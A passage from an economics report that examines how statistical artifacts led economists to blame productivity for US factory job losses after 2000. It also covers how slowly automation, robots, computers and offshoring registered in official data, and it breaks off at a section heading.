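But an identity cannot establish a cause. Higher productivity makes goods cheaper, and if people buy enough more of them, factories need as many workers as before. The Council of Economic Advisers argued that demand had not risen enough, and gave the example of compact discs that fall in price from $20 to $10. If customers then buy 15 instead of 10, they spend $150 instead of $200. If the price halved because each worker now makes twice as many discs, the 15 discs need only three-quarters of the labor that the 10 did. Farming had lost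 jobs in the same way, because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper.

The identity also depends on accurate output figures, and Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, showed that those figures were misleading for most of manufacturing.

### Better computers looked like more output

Statisticians measure real output by dividing the value of what an industry produces by a price index. They adjust the index for quality, so a better product at the same price counts as a price cut. In Houseman's example, buyers will pay 15 percent more for a new computer because it is faster and has more memory. Making 100 of the new computers therefore counts as the same real output as making 115 of the old ones.

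Houseman considers such adjustments correct in principle, but computers and chips improved so quickly that they distorted the total for manufacturing. Between 1977 and 2016, the measured real output of the computer and electronics industry rose by 19,257 percent. Output rose by 45 percent in the rest of manufacturing and by 169 percent in the private sector excluding computers. The industry always accounted for less than 15 percent of manufacturing's value added, which is the value of its output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys.

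The table gives the growth of real manufacturing output as a percentage of growth in the private sector.

| Period | As published | Without the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 99 | 94 |
| 1979–2000 | 97 | 45 |
| 2000–2016 | 63 | 12 |

Houseman then applied the identity to 1977–2016, when factory employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than private employment. With computers included, faster productivity growth accounts for 85 percent of the gap and slower output growth for 15 percent. Without them, productivity accounts for 39 percent and output for 61 percent. Imports are an obvious possible cause of the slower output growth.

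Although leaving out the fastest-growing industry would make any sector look weaker, better computer chips cannot explain why textile mills and furniture plants closed. After 2000, all 21 manufacturing industries lost jobs. The chip industry's measured productivity also had little to do with automation, since its factories had been highly automated for years. Much of its production was moving to Asia, so the industry could cut American jobs while its measured output rose rapidly.

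Houseman's most striking example of the error is a 2017 Ball State University report. It used a version of the identity to conclude that the computer industry needed 3.9 million fewer workers because of productivity growth between 2000 and 2010, more than five times the number of jobs the industry lost. The estimate was so large because the statistics count a faster computer as more output, even if it takes just as many people to build.

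The car industry shows a milder version of the effect. Between 2000 and 2007, the number of vehicles built in the United States fell nearly 5 percent a year, while the industry's measured real output grew about 3.5 percent a year. Better cars explain some of the difference, and the relocation of parts production and assembly may explain more.

### Cheaper parts looked like higher productivity

A second distortion came from the prices of imported parts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys American producers about what they charge and importers about what they pay, and compares the price of the same item at the same firm over time. So when a manufacturer switches from an American supplier to a cheaper foreign one, neither survey records the saving. Houseman, Kurz and colleagues (2010), in *Offshoring and the State of American Manufacturing*, worked out how this affects the productivity figures.

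Suppose a chair factory with 10 workers sells 1,000 chairs a year at $100 each. It buys the frames for $50 each from an American supplier, which also has 10 workers and, for simplicity, buys no materials. A Chinese firm then offers identical frames for $25. The factory switches, and the American supplier closes.

Neither supplier has changed its price, so the index shows no change in the cost of frames. The factory's spending on frames has fallen from $50,000 to $25,000, and statisticians who see no fall in price conclude that it is using half as many. It now appears to make 1,000 chairs from 500 frames. The table values everything at the original prices.

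| | Before the switch | After, in reality | After, in the statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of chairs | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Imported frames | $0 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| US value added | $100,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| US workers | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Value added per worker | $5,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 |

If imports took half of an industry's work and half its jobs, with no change in actual productivity, but the statistics showed output falling by only a quarter, measured productivity would rise by half. Analysts who treat employment as output divided by productivity would then attribute more than half of the job losses to higher productivity.

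The general formula, which Houseman and her co-authors took from Erwin Diewert and Alice Nakamura, is

*B* = (1 + *i*) × *s* × *d*

where *B* is the overstatement of the change in input prices, *i* is measured inflation, *s* is the share of purchases that moves to the cheaper supplier and *d* is that supplier's discount. In the chair example, *i* is zero, *s* is 100 percent and *d* is 50 percent, so the index misses a price fall of 50 percent.

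The actual shift was more gradual, with imports rising from less than 17 percent of manufacturers' materials in 1997 to 25 percent in 2007. Official figures showed real value added in manufacturing growing about 3 percent a year, and Houseman and colleagues estimate that the error accounted for 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of that. Outside the computer industry, measured growth was about 0.9 percent a year, and the error may account for a fifth to a half of it.

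The range is wide because nobody collects systematic data on the discounts. The researchers relied on case studies and on price records for imports from richer and poorer countries. Chinese semiconductor wafers, for instance, cost about 40 percent less than identical American ones. Some of the other price gaps probably reflected lower quality. Among importers that seemed to have switched suppliers for the same narrowly defined product, the discounts were smaller but still sizable.

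From 2002, when imports from China were rising fast, the official price index for imported materials rose noticeably faster than the one for domestic materials. If imports had really been getting relatively more expensive, manufacturers would have had little reason to keep switching to them, so a large error in the indexes is plausible. Collecting the same prices more often would not solve the problem, because the saving from switching can be found only by asking the buyer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had proposed a survey of buyers by 2009 but was still designing it in 2010.

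Imports could raise productivity even in accurate statistics, because they tended to close the most labor-intensive plants. In Houseman's account of a study by Thomas Holmes, imports hit makers of wooden bedroom and dining furniture especially hard. Most of the large plants closed between 1997 and 2007, and employment halved. Of two very large surviving plants that Holmes looked at, one made furniture for customers to assemble, and the other imported all its wooden furniture from China. Average output per worker rises when plants like these replace traditional workshops, but imports are the underlying cause.

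The Council of Economic Advisers recognized in 2004 that moving low-skilled work abroad had contributed to productivity growth, but it still treated productivity and trade as separate causes in its two calculations.

### Factory workers on other payrolls

The establishment survey also did not count factory workers employed by staffing firms as manufacturing workers. Houseman found that between 1989 and 2000, measured factory employment fell by about 700,000, or 4 percent, while the number of agency workers in factories rose by about a million. With those workers included, factory employment rose by 1.3 percent.

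Government economists knew about this problem in 2004. The Council of Economic Advisers calculated that counting a third of all agency workers as manufacturing workers would eliminate the decline of the 1990s. The Congressional Budget Office attributed between 0.5 million and 1 million of the 2.2 million factory jobs lost from 1979 to 2000 to temporary staffing, and called the downward trend partly a "statistical artifact."

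They took this as a sign that the long decline was less serious than it looked. It should also have made the losses after 2000 look more unusual, because if the number of people working in factories was steady or rising until then, the sudden drop that followed did not continue an old trend. Contracting out probably explains little of that drop, since agency workers are usually the first to lose their jobs when demand weakens.

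Moving workers to a staffing agency can raise a plant's measured productivity. If the plant moves its lowest-paid packers and keeps its machinists, value added per remaining employee goes up, even though everyone is doing the same work as before.

### The wrong question about trade

Better statistics might not have been enough, because most economists who studied trade were looking at national wages. Paul Krugman, who had helped establish the view that trade did only modest harm, reconsidered it in an essay quoted in Noahpinion's *delong vs krugman on globalization* (2018). He wrote that research in the 1990s had focused on the incomes of "broad labor classes" and neglected workers in particular industries and communities, which he called "a major mistake" that he had shared.

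National averages hid losses in pay as well as in jobs. If imports cut the pay of one in every hundred less-educated workers by 30 percent, the group's average pay falls by only 0.3 percent.

The evidence was also out of date. In passages reproduced in a Japanese blog post, *グローバリゼーション* (himaginary, 2018), Krugman argues that the estimates made around 1995 were probably right about the years they covered, but that they used data from a couple of years earlier and trade with developing countries then grew far more than anyone had expected. In a lecture described in the University of Melbourne's *Paul Krugman*, he stressed that an increase in spending on Chinese goods from 1 to 3 percent of national income does much more damage if it happens within a few years.

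### The case for productivity

The economist Brad DeLong did not accept Krugman's retreat. In Equitable Growth's *Globalization*, he replied that technology accounts for the "overwhelming bulk" of the decline in semi-skilled factory work as a share of employment. DeLong considers that share, which fell smoothly for decades, a better guide than the number of factory jobs. Bertrand found the same pattern in official data, where manufacturing's share of employment fell in almost a straight line from the mid-1960s to the early 2010s, with little sign of a break when China joined the WTO.

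DeLong also argued that the dollars Americans spent on Chinese goods came back as investment, much of it in housing. Construction then hired the same kinds of workers that factories were laying off, at least until 2008. Houseman cites research with the same conclusion, that the housing boom hid some of the damage, which means the damage became visible when the boom ended.

Manufacturing's share of employment can fall steadily even when the number of factory jobs changes suddenly. If total employment grows by 2 percent a year and the number of factory workers stays the same, manufacturing's share shrinks by about 2 percent a year. If total employment then stops growing, the share keeps shrinking at that rate only if factories cut 2 percent of their jobs every year. The long trend toward services could have continued as before while factories began laying people off on an unprecedented scale.

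Supporters of the productivity explanation also pointed to output. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Manufacturing Trends*, real factory output in early 2005 was more than 30 percent higher than at a similar point after the 1991 recession, with 2.5 million fewer workers. However, the output figure includes computers, which makes it harder to interpret.

Forbes noted that other countries were losing factory jobs too. Japan had lost about a sixth of its factory jobs since 1995, and China 15 percent. This seemed to point to a worldwide cause, such as technology. The comparison looks weaker over a longer period. Houseman cites a US International Trade Commission analysis which found that between 1998 and 2014 factory employment grew significantly in China and South Korea and fell by almost 9 percent in Germany. Among the five leading manufacturing countries, only Japan lost a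 similar percentage to America, and its working-age population shrank by more than 9 percent while America's grew by over 16 percent.

Two further findings count against productivity as the main cause of the collapse in factory jobs after 2000. Houseman cites research by Acemoglu and his co-authors showing that when productivity rose quickly in industries that invested heavily in information technology, output fell and employment fell even faster. Better machines should have lowered costs and raised output, so this pattern is closer to what one would expect if imports had closed the most labor-intensive plants. The productivity explanation also requires weak demand for goods, but after 2000 Americans' purchases of manufactured goods grew faster than their purchases of services, after adjusting for inflation.

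Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018), in *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, find evidence in detailed firm and plant records that both trade and technology contributed to the decline, and stress that the total contribution of either is difficult to estimate. Productivity and the shift to services probably explain a good deal of manufacturing's long decline as a share of employment, but the evidence that they caused the sudden job losses after 2000 is much weaker.

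### How long the explanation lasted

In December 2008, the Congressional Budget Office changed its explanation for the loss of factory jobs. By then, the economy had recovered from the 2001 recession and entered another, and factories had lost another half a million jobs between early 2004 and the end of 2007. *Factors Underlying the Decline in Manufacturing Employment Since 2000* (2008) acknowledges that the office had expected some of the jobs to return. The report attributes the losses to two related developments, rapid productivity growth and stronger foreign competition, and finds that weak demand at home explains only a small part of them.

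The office also compared industries and found that employment had tended to fall most where imports had gained the most market share. In clothing, imports rose from 50 percent of the US market in 1999 to 73 percent in 2007. The comparison showed only a correlation and did not isolate China's role. But it required just published figures on jobs and trade, and it came more than two years before the first draft of *The China Syndrome*.

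The statistical problems took longer to sort out. In *Outsourcing, Offshoring, and Productivity Measurement in U.S. Manufacturing*, Houseman (2007) warned that outsourcing and offshoring were probably inflating productivity growth. The estimate of the import-price error came in 2010, and the 1977–2016 calculation with and without computers came in 2018. The old explanation was still circulating in late 2016, when the *New York Times* reporter Binyamin Appelbaum wrote that American manufacturing could not revive because it had never collapsed, citing record output after inflation.

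## How long did automation and computers take to register?

Economists who blamed productivity for the loss of factory jobs usually meant automation, but for most of the postwar period the government did not count the machines. In the 1950s and 1960s, many Americans blamed automation for unemployment it had not caused. When robots and office computers later took over a lot of work, economists needed two decades or more to measure the effect on jobs.

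### The automation alarm

American unemployment was about 3 percent when the Korean War ended in 1953. It then rose and fell with the business cycle, but each recovery left it higher than the one before. Many people linked this rise to the dramatic new machinery of the 1950s. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes a growing "automation panic" among the press and the public by the mid-1960s over computer-directed machines that could run assembly lines and do secretarial work.

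In 1962 Congress passed a law to retrain workers, and in August 1964 it created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. The 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and, from mid-1965, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson took no part in recommendations about computers because IBM sold them. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), attributed the high unemployment of the previous decade to weak demand rather than faster technological progress.

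Their reasoning starts from simple arithmetic. If workers produce more per hour and more people want jobs, the economy has to sell more just to keep unemployment where it is:

output growth needed = productivity growth + labor force growth − yearly fall in hours worked

The Commission expected productivity to grow by 2.8 percent a year over the next decade and the labor force by 1.9 percent, while working hours kept falling slowly. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. It had grown by only 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, down from 5.2 percent in the preceding six years, and the Commission calculated that another 0.4 points a year would have prevented the rise in unemployment. Productivity growth had increased from 2 percent a year before 1945 to 3.2 percent after the war, but much of the increase came from farming. Outside agriculture,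 productivity growth rose only from 2 to 2.5 percent.

The members summed up their view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work." They thought new machines strongly influenced which workers lost their jobs, but that demand mostly determined how many people were unemployed and for how long.

Falling unemployment soon supported their view. Congress cut taxes in early 1964, when unemployment was around 5.4 percent. The rate was 5.1 percent when the law creating the Commission passed and 4.0 percent when the members finished writing. By the time their report came out in February 1966, it was 3.8 percent, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that the economy was already booming when Congress set up the Commission.

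The best evidence was that the unemployment rate of people with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent in 1965, while the rate for college graduates fell only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent. If machines had made workers with little schooling unemployable, stronger demand should have helped them least. The Commission compared the labor market to a line of applicants, in which employers start with the people they find most attractive and reach the back only when they need many workers.

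The Commission was right about general unemployment. The evidence is only a before-and-after comparison, and spending on the Vietnam War helped lower the rate along with the tax cut. But the claim that machines were making full employment impossible was wrong whether the new jobs came from the war spending or the tax cut.

The forecasts were less successful. At the Commission's request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that factory jobs would grow from 17.3 million in 1964 to 19.7 million in 1975, assuming that policy kept unemployment at 3 percent. Factory employment instead stayed around 18 million for the rest of the century.

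The members also knew how much displacement the national rate concealed. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs in seven years. They pointed out that some displacement never enters the statistics. A firm may find other work for the people whose jobs disappear, a worker may quit because a layoff looks likely, and an occupation can change completely while its title stays the same. Five members, including Reuther, complained that the report lacked urgency.

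The Commission reached its verdict nearly 13 years after the Korean War ended. Unemployment figures came out promptly throughout that period, but they could not show whether machines or weak demand caused the unemployment. Mistaking one cause for the other mattered because they call for different remedies. The Commission attributed the years of high unemployment to "passive public policy."

### Who counted the robots?

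Robots had only just come into use at the time of the alarm. General Motors installed the first robot on an assembly line in 1961, at a plant in Trenton, New Jersey, where it unloaded a die-casting press, according to The Henry Ford's museum record *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*.

The Census Bureau first surveyed manufacturers about robots and other advanced equipment in 1988, 27 years later, and repeated the survey in 1991 and 1993. The survey went to about 10,500 plants, according to the National Science Foundation's data catalog. The Defense Department used the answers to track the spread of technology, and other agencies used them to judge how competitive American industry was. None of the main uses listed in the catalog involves jobs.

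The Census Bureau's *Manufacturing technology* (1994) reported the survey's 1993 results reasonably promptly, in November 1994. But it counted how many plants used each technology, planned to use it or did neither, so a plant with one robot counted the same as a plant with 500.

The series ended just as robots began to spread quickly. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) reports that the number of industrial robots in the United States and western Europe rose fourfold between 1993 and 2007. American industry had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s, 0.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in the late 2000s. The Census Bureau did not regularly count robots in American plants during those years.

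The Census Bureau added questions about robots to its survey of manufacturers for 2018, which covered about 50,000 plants. It asked how many robots each plant had, how many it had bought that year and how much it had spent on them. The bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* explains that the questions were meant to fill a gap in the data, including on when robots replace workers and when they complement them.

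The Census Bureau's *Supplementary Supporting Materials Regarding Robotics Use Questions* describes the preparation that even a simple count of robots took. Staff first wanted to ask what a plant's robots were worth. They dropped the question after testing it on companies because, according to Bureau slides, accountants write a robot's value down to zero while it is still working, so a plant full of ten-year-old robots might have reported a value of zero.

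The Census Bureau discussed its first findings with outside experts in June 2020, according to its *2018 Data Measures Automation in U.S. Businesses* (2020). A detailed study by Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023) followed in March 2023. It found that large plants were much more likely to have robots, that a plant's age mattered less, and that plants with robots also invested more in other equipment. These findings describe which plants buy robots but do not establish whether anyone lost a job because of them, which would require following the same plants for several years.

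### What did robots do to jobs?

Economists who didn't want to wait for official figures used data from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that collects delivery numbers from national robot associations. But the federation's data don't assign about 30 percent of robots to any industry, and they have no industry breakdown for the United States before 2004.

Graetz and Michaels (2015), in *Robots at Work*, made the first systematic study of robots' economic effects. Fifty-four years after the robot in Trenton, they wrote that there was almost no hard evidence on the subject. They compared 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, when the number of robots per million hours of work rose from 0.58 to 1.48. In six large economies, the price of robots roughly halved between 1990 and 2005, and it fell by about four-fifths after adjustment for quality.

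A booming industry may buy robots and hire workers at the same time, so Graetz and Michaels used an instrument that predated the boom. They identified the American occupations of 1980 whose work robots could at least partly do by 2012, then calculated the share of each industry's working hours in those occupations. For example, an industry that employed many welders in 1980 had more to gain when robots became cheap.

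In an earlier version of their paper, Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth and raised wages. They found no significant effect on total hours worked, although some of their estimates were negative and nearly significant. They also found some evidence that low-skilled workers lost hours and that middle-skilled workers lost fewer. The main results were similar in the final journal version (Graetz and Michaels 2018).

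Acemoglu and Restrepo studied American places instead, using the same 722 commuting zones as *The China Syndrome*. For each zone *c*, they calculated

exposure = Σᵢ ℓᵢ × *R*ᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the share of the zone's workers who were in industry *i* in 1970, and *R*ᵢ is the growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry, minus the robots it would have added simply by expanding. If 10 percent of a zone's workers made cars in 1970 and carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers, cars contribute two robots per thousand workers to the zone's exposure.

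They measured *R*ᵢ in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. The reasoning is the same as for the eight countries in *The China Syndrome*. Both approaches have the same weakness, because some other shock could have hit the same industries throughout the rich world.

The most obvious alternative explanation is Chinese competition, but within manufacturing the industries that added the most robots tended to face less growth in Chinese imports (the correlation is −0.39). This also makes it unlikely that the effects the China studies attributed to imports were really caused by robots, although automation may still have biased their estimates. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that employment and wages in the most exposed zones had followed no unusual trend between 1970 and 1990, and that their results did not depend on the car industry, which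 had 38 percent of the robots.

The robots added between 1993 and 2007 lowered the average zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots. The employment loss was about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops and other local businesses where factory workers no longer spent their pay.

The national effect should be smaller, since people everywhere benefit when robots make goods cheaper. Using a model of trade between the zones, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 percent. The abstract of their first draft, from 2017, gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017),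 a summary of the draft, repeats their caution that net effects are hard to measure.

| | Graetz and Michaels | Acemoglu and Restrepo |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Industries in 17 countries | 722 American commuting zones |
| Total work | No significant change in hours | Employment rate down 0.2 points per robot per thousand workers |
| Wages | Higher | 0.42 percent lower |
| Workers hit hardest | Low-skilled | Routine manual and assembly workers |

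Anthropic, an AI company, cited the robot studies in March 2026 as an example of economists reaching opposing conclusions even in hindsight. The wage results do conflict, but the employment results are easier to reconcile, because an effect can be negative and still too small to distinguish from zero, and because a comparison of industries leaves out the shops that close when a factory lays people off. Both teams found that less-skilled or routine workers bore the losses. However, they relied on the same industry data, so neither study is an independent check on errors in the robot counts.

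Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each additional robot eliminated 3.3 jobs. If they are right, adding one robot per thousand workers, or 130,000 robots in an economy of 130 million jobs, would have eliminated about 430,000 jobs over 14 years. That is roughly 30,000 a year, a quarter of the margin of error on a single month's change in payrolls, so no national total could have revealed the loss. The first estimate for the United States came 24 years after rapid growth in robot use began and ten years after the period it covered had ended.

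### Computers and middle-wage jobs

Computers reached far more workers than robots did. The first mass-market personal computers went on sale in 1977, and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compiles official figures on how quickly they spread. In 1984, when the Census Bureau began asking, 25 percent of employed adults used a computer at work. The share rose to 46 percent in 1993 and 56 percent in 2003.

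Computers are good at routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, such as keeping accounts, filing and checking forms. Many of the people who did this work earned middling wages. Managers and engineers near the top of the pay scale, and cleaners and care workers near the bottom, did work that was harder to reduce to rules. If computers take over routine tasks, the share of employment in the middle of the pay scale shrinks and the shares at both ends grow, a pattern economists call job polarization.

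The start of displacement is hard to date exactly because clerical and administrative workers' share of employment fell gradually. Esposito and Zhang also looked for displacement in 84 industries, ranked by how closely the automation patents of the 1980s matched their employees' work. By 1982, firms that predated 1977 had lost noticeably more jobs in the more exposed industries. The extra loss was 5.0 percent of an industry's 1978 employment for each standard deviation of exposure (standard error 1.8 points).

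That would put the onset in the late 1970s or early 1980s, but the date is uncertain. Two recessions had begun since January 1980, and the industries with the most automation patents may simply have been the ones that recessions hurt most. When the researchers ranked industries by their share of routine mental work, which is closer to what office computers do, they found only small and imprecise differences, perhaps because nearly every industry employed clerks and so their exposure differed little.

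People at the time were mostly asking other questions. A National Academies report on the economy of the 1980s called the rapid adoption of new technology essential for growth in jobs and wages. In 1987 Solow, who had served on the automation commission, remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Graetz and Michaels cite a 2002 study by Kevin Stiroh, published 15 years after Solow's remark, as evidence that computers had raised productivity in American industries. Later research by Acemoglu and others found that the gains were concentrated in the industries that made the computers. Houseman showed that measured productivity in those industries can be a poor indicator of automation.

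David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out the explanation based on routine tasks in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* in 2003. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning documented polarization in Britain in 2007, and Autor and David Dorn linked it to the growth of low-paid service jobs in the United States in 2013. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat this research as growing evidence that automation contributed to polarization and wage inequality.

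Recognition took about 20 years, counting from the early 1980s to the 2003 article, or 26 years counting from the first mass-market computers. Neither figure is exact, because economists had published evidence in the 1990s that computers changed the demand for skills. But that work mainly divided workers by education, and comparing college graduates with everyone else tends to hide a loss in the middle. A bookkeeper and a janitor might both have finished school at 18, though only the bookkeeper's work was easy to computerize.

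The slow pace also made the change hard to notice. If an occupation's share of employment falls from 18 to 12 percent over 30 years, it loses 0.2 percentage points a year. In a workforce of 100 million, that is 200,000 jobs a year, spread across every industry and region, and in many years retirements alone could account for them. Researchers could see the pattern only after they had several decades of data and a way to sort occupations by the tasks people did.

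### Why new work registers later than lost work

Computers also created jobs, and statistics tend to record new kinds of work later than they record the loss of old ones. When a bank closes its typing pool, its payroll shrinks at once. Typists already have an occupational code, so the next occupational estimates show the loss under that code. The first people in a new occupation have no code of their own, so they are counted under existing ones.

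The official list of occupations changes only about once a decade. Until data scientists got their own category in 2018, they were counted under miscellaneous mathematical occupations, according to the Congressional Research Service. Their jobs were always in the national total, but anyone looking for work that computers had created could not have identified them.

In a study cited by Esposito and Zhang, Autor and others compared eight decades of job titles collected by the Census Bureau and found that about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that had not existed in 1940.

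Dating that work is much harder. Nobody can be confident about when computers created the most new work, because two methods of measuring it give opposite trends. In the same study's data, titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of employment in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s for 11.4 percent in 2000, which would put a surge of new work some 20 years after the first personal computers. Jeffrey Lin, who compared the lists of titles differently, estimated that the share of new work fell from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000.

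Some new work also begins outside payrolls. A programmer who leaves a job to start a company disappears from the establishment survey until the company hires someone or puts its founder on the payroll. In 2024 the number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Esposito and Zhang estimate from these businesses' average receipts that the increase was equivalent to about 1.3 million payroll jobs. Most such businesses are part-time, however, so the increase in full-time work was smaller, and the count does not show what caused the growth. The household survey does include the self-employed, so they are not missing from official statistics altogether.

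New companies matter because they account for so much hiring. Between 1982 and 1998, companies in their first year as employers added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, according to Esposito and Zhang. Those between one and five years old lost a net 0.44 million, and older ones lost 0.52 million. By 1998, companies that had first hired someone in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of payroll workers.

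These figures are limited evidence about the effect of computers. Companies start with no employees, so they always add jobs in their first year, and many of the new companies were restaurants or builders doing familiar work. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the totals do not identify an effect of technology. Their comparison of industries would be better evidence if new companies had grown fastest where automation eliminated the most jobs. By 1998 the difference was in that direction, at 5.9 percent of 1978 employment, but its standard error was 7.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

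### Does late recording exaggerate job losses?

If statistics capture job losses immediately but job gains only after a delay, they overstate the net loss for as long as the gains continue. Suppose software eliminates 10,000 jobs a year and creates 9,000, but the new jobs take two years to appear in the figures. After five years, 50,000 jobs have been lost and 45,000 created, a net loss of 5,000. The figures include only the 27,000 jobs created in the first three years, so they show a net loss of 23,000.

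Esposito and Zhang simulate this for AI. In their model, AI systems become 50 percent more efficient over about seven years, and starting a new project takes a quarter less effort. Companies use the better AI to do existing work with fewer paid hours. Their sales grow only gradually, and new products need time to develop, so total hours fall before they recover. Hours are lowest after nearly four years, at 0.23 percent below their starting level, and return to that starting level after about seven years.

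The researchers then assume that hours in new activities reach the statistics with an average delay of one to three years. With this delay, the recorded fall is between 0.6 and 1.0 percent, and the recorded recovery comes after 7.7 to 11.7 years. If jobs fell in proportion to hours in an economy with 150 million payroll jobs, the true loss would be about 350,000 jobs and the recorded loss would be between 900,000 and 1.5 million. The true loss is hardly larger than the average benchmark revision, but the recorded loss would probably alarm people.

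These numbers depend entirely on the model. Nobody has measured the recording delay, and the researchers chose a range for it. If the same improvement in AI arrived all at once, hours would fall by 4.6 percent immediately. If higher incomes led people to work less than the main version assumes, hours would still be about half a percent below their starting level after 15 years. Both researchers are affiliated with micro1, an AI data company, and so have an interest in how people see AI's effect on employment. They count contractors who produce AI training data among the new workers missing from payrolls, but estimate that this work amounts to only tens of thousands of full-time jobs.

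The simulation also assumes that statistics record lost work without delay, but often they don't. The pooled estimates by occupation understate a sudden fall at first. Payroll surveys miss both displaced and new freelancers, because freelance work isn't on a payroll. To study how illustrators lose commissions to image generators, economists have had to use data from the online platforms where illustrators sell their work. Whether official figures overstate or understate displacement on balance therefore depends on which workers lose out and how late the new jobs appear.

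## Can employers and workers say why jobs disappear?

Economists took years to work out why jobs had disappeared, partly because the regular surveys did not record the reason. A government could try to find out sooner by asking the employers who cut the jobs or the workers who lost them. The United States tried this in 2004, when many people feared that office work would soon move overseas, as factory work had.

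### The service offshoring alarm

By the early 2000s, the internet and cheap data transmission allowed American companies to have software written, phones answered and accounts kept in countries such as India. Some private researchers predicted that offshoring would eliminate 100,000 to 500,000 information technology jobs within a few years, according to GAO's *International Trade* (2004). In seven of the industries people worried about, including telecommunications, accounting, legal services and computer systems design, employment had already fallen by 9 percent between early 2001 and spring 2004, from 7.19 million to 6.53 million, compared with a 1 percent fall in total nonfarm employment.

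Five members of Congress asked GAO what federal data showed about offshoring, and GAO found that the data showed little about it. The term had no agreed definition, and the job counts could not separate the effects of offshoring from those of the 2001 recession or the collapse of the technology boom. Computer systems design had grown by 11.1 percent a year between 1990 and 2001, against 1.7 percent for all nonfarm employment, so some decline was likely in any case. Imports of business, professional and technical services had risen from $21.2 billion in 1997 to $37.5 billion in 2002, but the figures did not show which of these services American employees had previously produced.

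The import figures were doubtful. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that official figures showed a fall in imports of computer and data processing services from countries like India between 2001 and 2002, but Bivens did not believe the figures. GAO's *International Trade* (2005) found significant differences between American and Indian data on the same trade.

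According to CRN's *Offshoring Data To Get Recrunched*, the White House suppressed the results of a 2004 Commerce Department study on offshoring, and Congress then paid for a new two-year study by the National Academy of Public Administration. In December 2005, Nextgov's *Scant data on overseas outsourcing* quoted GAO's conclusion that "no federal data series directly measures the extent of offshoring or its effects."

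### How the government asked employers

One federal program did ask employers why they had laid people off. Brown and Siegel (2005), in *Mass layoff data indicate outsourcing and offshoring work*, describe how the Mass Layoff Statistics program worked:

1. State agencies searched unemployment insurance records for workplaces with at least 50 employees where at least 50 people had filed new claims within five weeks.
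2. An analyst phoned the employer and asked whether the layoff would last more than 30 days, how many people it affected and what the economic reason was.
3. The analyst assigned the answer to one of about 25 standard reasons, such as bankruptcy, import competition or insufficient work.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the detailed results about seven weeks after each quarter ended. Participation was voluntary, but 95 percent of employers took part in 2004.

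Until the end of 2003, "overseas relocation" was one of the standard reasons employers could give for layoffs. They gave it for about 13,000 of the 1.5 million laid-off workers in that year's figures (0.9 percent), almost all of them in manufacturing. But officials told GAO that some employers who had moved work abroad might have given another reason, such as financial difficulty or reorganization.

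In January 2004, the Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore began asking employers directly whether a layoff involved moving work to another location within the company, and whether it involved moving work to a different company under contract. If an employer said yes to either question, the bureau asked where the work had gone and how many of the layoffs resulted from the move. The bureau also dropped "overseas relocation" from its list of reasons for layoffs, because it describes what a company did rather than why.

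The direct questions revealed cases that the list of reasons would have missed. In 2004, 73,217 people lost their jobs in layoffs that involved moving work elsewhere, and employers gave reorganization as the reason for 54 percent of those job losses.

Brown and Siegel report that employers attributed 36,246 layoffs in 2004 to moving work within the United States, more than twice the 16,197 they attributed to moving it abroad. Mexico and China accounted for about half of the moves abroad. Manufacturers made about two-thirds of the layoffs that involved moving work. In professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and much of software, only 1,244 people lost their jobs because work moved, whether within the country or abroad. The figures gave little support to the fear that office jobs were leaving the country in large numbers.

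### What the program missed

The program excluded workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, which had 44 percent of the jobs. It also missed gradual layoffs. If a bank with 400 accounting clerks dismissed 30 every two months, it would cut 180 jobs in a year without reaching 50 claims in five weeks. A company that kept its American programmers but did all its new hiring in India laid nobody off, so it did not appear either. *Unemployment Through Layoffs and Offshore Outsourcing* (Levine 2010) concludes that the program probably understated offshoring, particularly of white-collar service jobs.

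The Bureau of Labor Statistics re-interviewed some employers and found that they understood the questions, but that its usual contact was often too junior to know about a decision to move work. Many employers could not say how many jobs had gone. In 2004 they gave no number for 98 of 480 relocations, or 20 percent. In 2011 they gave none for 117 of 233, or half, according to the Bureau's *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2011* (2012).

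### Why 11,000 layoffs and 76,000 lost jobs can both be right

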